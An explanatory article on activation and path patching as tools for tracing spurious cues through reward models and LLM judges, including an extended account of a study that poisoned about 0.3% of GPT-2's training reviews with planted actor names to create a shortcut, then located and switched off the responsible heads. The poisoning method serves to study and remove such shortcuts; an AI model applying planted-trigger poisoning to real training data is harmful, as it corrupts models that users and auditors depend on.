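Activation patching avoids much of the damage that zeroing can cause, because it replaces an internal value with one that the model produced on a matching input. Researchers can repeat this for many parts of the model to trace a cue from the input to the output. They disagree about whether knowing this route strengthens the evidence that the model relies on the cue.

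### How activation patching works

Suppose an auditor suspects that a judge favours answers with a recent date. When the judge compares two answers, the auditor measures the logit difference, here the judge's raw score for answer 1 minus its raw score for answer 2.

1. She prepares two inputs that differ only in the cue. In one, answer 1 has the label "2025", and in the other it has the label "1950".
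2. She runs the judge on the 2025 input and stores an internal value, such as the output of one attention head. The logit difference is +3, so the judge picks answer 1.
3. She runs the judge on the 1950 input. The logit difference is −1, so the judge picks answer 2.
4. She runs the judge on the 1950 input again, but overwrites that head's output with the stored value. The later layers then compute their outputs as usual. The logit difference is now +2.

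Changing the date opened a gap of 3 − (−1) = 4 between the two runs, and the patch closed 2 − (−1) = 3 of it, or 75%. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, write this share as

> (patched − unpatched) / (source − unpatched)

where "source" is the logit difference in the run that supplied the stored value. A share of 0 means the patch did nothing, and 1 means it reproduced the date's whole effect. The auditor repeats the last step for every head and layer to see which of them carry the effect.

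The shares don't have to add up to 100%. A late head's output already reflects how earlier layers processed the date, so an early head and a late head on the same route could each restore 75%. In the extreme case, patching the judge's final state restores 100% without showing anything about the route.

What a patch traces depends on how the two inputs differ. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of a model that completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". Patching in values from a run on "The Louvre is in" shows which parts of the model handle the landmark, while using values from an Italian version of the sentence shows which parts handle the language. Setting a value to zero would disturb both the landmark and the language processing.

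For reward models, the software library *reward-lens* (2026) uses the preferred and dispreferred answers to a prompt as the two inputs, since preference data already contains such pairs. But the two answers usually differ in content, tone and length, so patching will identify parts of the model that respond to any of these. The library also copies values position by position, so the fiftieth word of one answer receives the value from the fiftieth word of the other, even if the two words are unrelated. To trace one cue, an auditor would still have to build pairs that differ only in that cue.

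### Patching in both directions

The auditor copied a value from the run with the recent date into the run with the old one. This tests whether the value is sufficient to produce the date's effect. Copying the old-date value into the recent-date run tests whether the recent-date value is necessary for the effect. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the two tests can give very different results. Suppose two heads both respond to the date, and a later layer combines their outputs:

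| What the later layer requires | Copy one head's recent-date value into the old-date run | Copy one head's old-date value into the recent-date run |
|---|---|---|
| Both heads | Nothing changes | The effect disappears |
| Either head | The full effect appears | Nothing changes |

An auditor who patched one head at a time in only one direction could miss both heads.

Path patching can show whether an attention head acts on the output directly or through another head. An ordinary patch can't, because it also changes everything that comes after it. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) used path patching to study how the language model GPT-2 small completes sentences like "Mary and John went shopping, and John gave a book to", where the next word should be "Mary". To test the route from one head (the sender) to a later one (the receiver), the researchers swap the sender's output, hold the other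 attention heads at their original values, and record what the receiver would now compute. They then run the model again with only the receiver changed to that recorded value, and measure the logit difference. They use these tests to map a circuit, the parts and connections that carry out a task. *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching* (2023) develops path patching into a formal way to state and test claims about where a behaviour is located.

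### An actor's name inside GPT-2

The most complete example of tracing a spurious cue is *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, by Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025). They trained GPT-2 to classify two-sentence extracts from film reviews as positive or negative. In about 0.3% of the training reviews, they replaced an actor's name with a planted one. One name, such as Tom Hanks, appeared only in positive reviews, and another, such as Nicolas Cage, only in negative ones. They chose the actors arbitrarily.

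Researchers first confirmed that the model relied on actors' names by changing its inputs. In positive test reviews, replacing the original name with the "bad" actor's lowered accuracy from 84% to 54%. In negative reviews, inserting the "good" actor's name lowered accuracy from 70% to 33%. The average drop was 33 points. When planted names appeared in 1% of the training reviews, the model misclassified nearly every review that contained the opposing name.

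#### Finding the heads

To trace the name's route through the model, the researchers used 200 positive reviews containing the "bad" name. They paired these with matching inputs that had a random name of the same gender and token count, so that every position lined up. Path patching showed that a few attention heads near the end of the network had most of the direct effect on the output. The most important was head 11.2 (head 2 in layer 11, the last layer), followed by 10.10 and 10.6. The researchers call these label heads.

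The researchers used a second round of path patching to look for earlier parts of the model that act through the label heads. The main one was the first MLP layer. MLP layers process each position separately and alternate with the attention layers. The researchers think early MLP layers retrieve information about the name, which the label heads then carry to the last position, where it pushes the output towards "negative".

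Head 11.2 also attended more to the planted name than to random names, so in this case the head both attended to the cue and affected the output. Only the patching showed the effect on the output, since an attention map would look the same if the head had picked up nothing of consequence from the name, as happens with attention sinks. In models trained with fewer planted names, the attention and output of the most important head no longer differed clearly between planted and random names.

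#### How much of the shortcut the circuit carries

The researchers then tested whether this circuit was sufficient. They ran the model on reviews with a random name and copied in the values that the "bad" name had produced, but only along the route from the first MLP layer through the label heads to the output.

| Reviews | Accuracy, random name | Accuracy, "bad" name | Accuracy, random name with the circuit's values from the "bad" name |
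|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 83.1% | 63.5% | 72.1% |
| Negative | 72.2% | 88.8% | 83.6% |

The circuit reproduced 57% of the name's effect on positive reviews and 69% on negative ones, by the paper's calculation. The rest of the effect must come through paths outside the circuit. These percentages are shares of a change in accuracy, which changes only when the model's prediction switches between positive and negative, so the circuit's share of the change in logits could be higher or lower.

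#### From heads back to words

Eshuijs and colleagues turned their findings into a method for scoring words, called head-based token attribution. It selects the heads whose output favours one label by more than a set amount, and gives the word at position i the score

> Σ (attention weight on i) × (logit difference that the head would write from the vector at i)

where the sum runs over the selected heads. Unlike an attention map, the score includes both factors in a word's contribution. In the two-word review from earlier, it would rank "dreadful" above "film".

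They tested how well the scores separated the planted name from random names in 1,000 positive reviews. The method did better than integrated gradients. It was about as good as LIME at ranking planted names above random ones, but left a wider gap between their scores, which makes a cut-off easier to choose. The method needs one run of the model, while LIME needs a thousand or more.

On reviews without a planted name, the method gave a high score to the rating "4/10", which the other two methods largely missed, so it may help find cues that nobody has planted. But it assigns its scores to the positions where information ends up. In "4/10", most of the score went to "10", and the researchers warn that a full stop could score highly because it holds information from the sentence before it.

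#### Switching the heads off

Finally, they switched off the label heads. The table shows accuracy before and after.

| Reviews | "Good" name | Original name | "Bad" name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 97.7% → 89.4% | 82.5% → 82.2% | 62.9% → 81.4% |
| Negative | 31.6% → 61.8% | 72.5% → 73.1% | 88.7% → 74.8% |

The average accuracy drop caused by an opposing name shrank from 30 points to 6. Accuracy rose where the name had been misleading, fell where it had been helpful, and hardly changed on reviews with their original names. General damage to the model would not produce this pattern. The model still relied on the name to some extent, since its accuracy was 11 points lower on negative reviews with the "good" name than on those with the original name.

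According to *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), evidence for a circuit is strong when patching restores the behaviour, ablation destroys it, a simpler replacement circuit preserves it, and the effect carries over to new examples. The actor study has only the first two of these results, and both are partial.

The list of heads does not carry over to other models. When Eshuijs and colleagues retrained GPT-2 with other actors or with more or fewer planted names, the top three heads changed, although they were always in the last three layers. The circuit also had more parts when the planted names were rarer. An auditor who receives a retrained model would have to trace the cue again before switching anything off.

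### Whether the route adds anything

One side of the dispute holds that Eshuijs and colleagues had already shown that the model relied on the name before they looked inside it. Accuracy fell by 33 points when they changed the name, and on this view a claim of reliance requires no further evidence. Tracing the effect to head 11.2 shows where it occurs in the model, but the model would have relied on the name just as much if a different head had been responsible.

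Patching also presupposes that changing the input changes the output, because it measures how much of the gap between two runs a patch restores. If "2025" and "1950" gave the same logit difference, the formula for the share restored would divide by zero. If patching and changed inputs seemed to give conflicting results about reliance, we would have to accept the result from changed inputs, because changing the inputs tests what "reliance" means.

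The other side replies that knowing the route lets people predict new cases and repair the model. The actor study suggests one such prediction. If the label heads respond to the name largely regardless of context, the model should also be at risk of misclassifying a positive review that mentions Nicolas Cage only to say that he isn't in the film. An auditor who had only swapped one actor for another would have less reason to expect this. But she would still have to write such reviews and run the model on them to test the prediction.

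The evidence on repair is stronger. It includes the actor study and *Opening LLM Judges* (Mukherjee and Sitaram, 2026), a study of 41 judges. Switching off the heads that carried position bias reduced the bias by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. The paper also reports that a correction reduced bias by 51% on data it was not derived from. A common attribution method would have been a poor guide to what to switch off, because its ranking of the judges' parts had a correlation of only 0.31 with the effects of removing them.

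Tracing the cue inside a judge model can also answer questions that changing its inputs leaves open. Feldhus, Baeumel and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Circuits Explain Format-Induced Inconsistency in LLM-as-a-Judge*, studied why judges contradict themselves when the output format changes. Gemma-3-12B, for example, rated the similarity of two descriptions of a boy jumping into a lake at 3 out of 5, but answered "No" when asked whether they were similar. Changing the format shows that it affects the judge's answer, but not whether the judge evaluates the descriptions differently or reaches the same evaluation and translates it badly into an answer.

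Researchers traced circuits for five judgment tasks in five models. Testing every connection would take too long, so they estimated each one's importance by multiplying the difference in the sender's value between two matched inputs by the receiver's gradient. They then checked these estimates by patching. In 21 of the 25 combinations of model and task, restoring at most 200 connections recovered nearly all of the difference in ratings between the matched inputs, while restoring random connections recovered almost none.

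The circuits for ratings and for yes-or-no answers shared parts in the middle and later layers, then split into separate branches near the output. Feldhus and colleagues conclude that the evaluation itself is fairly stable and that the inconsistency arises in the branches. A developer should therefore try to fix how the judge turns its evaluation into an answer before retraining it to evaluate better.

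They also set the shared parts to zero. Judgment collapsed, but four of the five models lost no more factual knowledge than when the same number of random parts were removed, and often much less. Gemma-3-12B lost more on some knowledge tests, so removing the shared parts as a repair would be riskier in that model.

Both sides are right about different claims. Changing the inputs is enough to show that a judge relies on a cue over some range of inputs, and a circuit diagram adds little to that evidence. Researchers do have to look inside the model to show how the cue reaches the output or to remove its effect without retraining. They still need to change the inputs to check whether the repair worked. The actor study, for example, measured the fall from 30 points to 6 by swapping names.

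### Results that depend on the measure and the matching input

Zhang and Nanda found that researchers can locate the same behaviour in different parts of a model depending on how they set up the patching. They compared two ways of making the second input. One replaces a key word with a similar word, such as one landmark with another. The other adds random noise to the key word's vector.

Earlier research using noise found that GPT-2 XL recalls facts mainly in its early-middle MLP layers. Zhang and Nanda reproduced a clear peak there with noise, but the peak was two to five times lower when they swapped words. On the name-completion task in GPT-2 small, the two methods identified different sets of heads. With noise, two of their three measures made one helpful head look harmful. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise produces internal values that the model doesn't normally encounter, and they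 recommend swapping words. The actor study followed this practice by using random names.

How much of the gap a patch appears to restore also depends on the measure. In the example of the dated answers, the patch moved the logit difference from −1 to +2, which is 75% of the way to +3. If the judge can give only two verdicts, the patch raised the probability of picking answer 1 from 27% to 88%, compared with 95% in the run with the recent date, so it restored nearly 90% of the gap in probability. If the auditor looks only at the verdict, the patch restored the whole gap, because the judge now picks answer 1.

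Heimersheim and Nanda generally trust the logit difference most, because a transformer's output is a sum of contributions and each one adds a roughly fixed amount to the logit difference. But this measure can mislead. If a patch broke the judge and left it with no preference, the logit difference would be 0, which counts as restoring 25% of the gap. They advise checking the score for each answer separately, since real restoration should raise the score for answer 1, not just lower the score for answer 2.

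### Patches that open an unused route

Researchers often want to patch only one direction within an internal vector, such as the one that seems to represent length. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) shows that such a patch can change the output through a route the model doesn't normally use.

Their simplest example is a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units. The units take the values (x, 0, x), and the output is their sum weighted by 0, 2 and 1. Only the third unit carries x to the output, because the first has no connection to the output and the second is always zero.

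Now we can patch the direction that points equally along the first and second units from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, where the hidden values start at (1, 0, 1). The two runs differ along this direction because their first units differ. The patch spreads that difference over both units, giving (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5, as if the input were 5. The direction therefore seems to carry the input to the output, although neither of its units does so in ordinary use.

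They found a similar case in GPT-2 small on the name-completion task. They trained a direction in one MLP layer so that patching it would make the model prefer the wrong name. The patch reduced the model's preference for the right name by 46.7% on average, whereas patching the whole layer increased it by 8%. When they removed the part of the direction that has no connection to the output, the reduction fell to 13.5%.

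Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They point out that the third unit of the toy network, which clearly determines the output, also fails the test that Makelov and colleagues use. Part of its direction lies where changes cannot affect the output, and with this part removed, patching from input 5 into input 1 gives 1.8 instead of 5. They also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak, because the patch flipped only 4.2% of the model's predictions. Makelov and colleagues had argued that a flip is too strict a test when several parts of a model contribute to a prediction.

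The criticism of the test is fair, but it doesn't explain why one direction should have a large effect when the layer containing it has almost none. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) give a general explanation in *Whose Effect Is It?*. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of patching each of a vector's perpendicular parts separately add up to the effect of replacing the whole vector. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the remainder has an effect in the opposite direction. In the GPT-2 case, the remainder of the layer would have to contribute about −55%, which is the layer's −8% minus the direction's 46.7%.

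Training a direction to have a large effect favours directions of this kind. In the language model Qwen2.5-0.5B, a direction trained in the usual way moved the verdict on film reviews three times as far as replacing the model's entire final state did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz instead trained directions to match the effect of the whole input, most of the excess disappeared.

An auditor who patches a trained "length direction" should therefore also patch the whole vector at the same place. If the direction has the larger effect, some of that effect probably comes from the training used to find it. This is less of a concern for the directions that Fein and colleagues erased from reward models, because those were differences between averages and were not trained to have a large effect.

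Mukherjee and Sitaram similarly say their experiments show that changing a judge's internal values can alter its verdict, but not that the judge used the same information to reach its verdict without the change.

### More than one explanation that fits

Even if every patch works as intended, the results may fit several accounts of what a network does. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network small enough to check every possibility. It had two hidden layers of three units and computed XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They found 85 circuits within it that each computed XOR correctly without the rest of the network. On average, each circuit had about 536 consistent interpretations of what its units compute. They also used patching to test two candidate algorithms and found 159 ways to match them perfectly to the network's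 units, with at least one for each algorithm.

Larger networks had even more explanations, although networks trained on several tasks at once had fewer. Nobody can list every circuit in a language model, so it is unclear how far the problem extends to models like GPT-2. Because of this problem, Feldhus and colleagues traced circuits in two of their judges with a second method, which found largely the same shared parts.

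An auditor can still claim that an actor's name changes the verdict if more than one circuit is correct, but not that the name acts only through one of them. Méloux and colleagues discuss the view that an explanation needs only to predict a model's behaviour and allow people to control it. By that standard, two circuits can both be acceptable if each allows a successful repair. But someone who switches off one of them could be wrong to assume that the cue has no other route.

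### Patching one part at a time

Researchers usually build circuit diagrams from separate measurements of each part. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, examine what such measurements can miss when parts interact.

Suppose head A feeds head B. Both have an output of 0 in the ordinary run, and B normally copies A. If a is A's output and b is B's, two possible rules for the model's output are

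> a + b
>
> a + b + a(b − a)

If a researcher patches A to 1, B copies it, and both rules give 2. If she patches B to 1 and leaves A at 0, both rules give 1. The two rules agree on every patch of a single head because the extra term is zero in all of them. But if she sets A to 1 and holds B at 0, the first rule gives 1 and the second gives 0. So she couldn't predict from single-head patches what would happen if she switched off B while A carried the cue.

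Kadu and colleagues calculate how much such a researcher could miss when each head responds linearly to earlier ones, as B does here. A rule for two heads with terms up to the third degree has 10 coefficients. Patching one head at a time can determine at most 7 combinations of them, which leaves at least 30.0% undetermined. For five heads, the rule has 56 coefficients and patching can determine at most 16 combinations, which leaves at least 71.4% undetermined.

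Connections in trained models are never perfectly linear, so single patches reveal something about these interactions. Kadu and colleagues recorded internal values in 185 runs of GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, patching two attention layers separately or together. Single patches could in principle distinguish all the rules they considered, but the evidence was often weak. In 171 of the 185 runs, patching both layers together made the kind of interaction in the example more than ten times as visible, in mean square, as patching them separately.

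They then measured an interaction directly in the name-completion circuit of GPT-2 small, comparing the effect of a late head before and after changing an earlier head that feeds it. In the median run, the late head's effect changed by only 2.62% of its typical size, so measuring it separately would have predicted the joint result closely. The largest change for any single case within a run was typically about 17%. Because they set the late head's output by hand, the experiment leaves out any influence of the earlier head on what the late head computes. They again found small changes on 24 new prompts, but a planned comparison with unrelated heads was inconclusive.

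When Eshuijs and colleagues tested their repair, they switched off the label heads together and measured accuracy on reviews with swapped names. The fall from 30 points to 6 therefore doesn't depend on assuming that the heads' separate effects add up.
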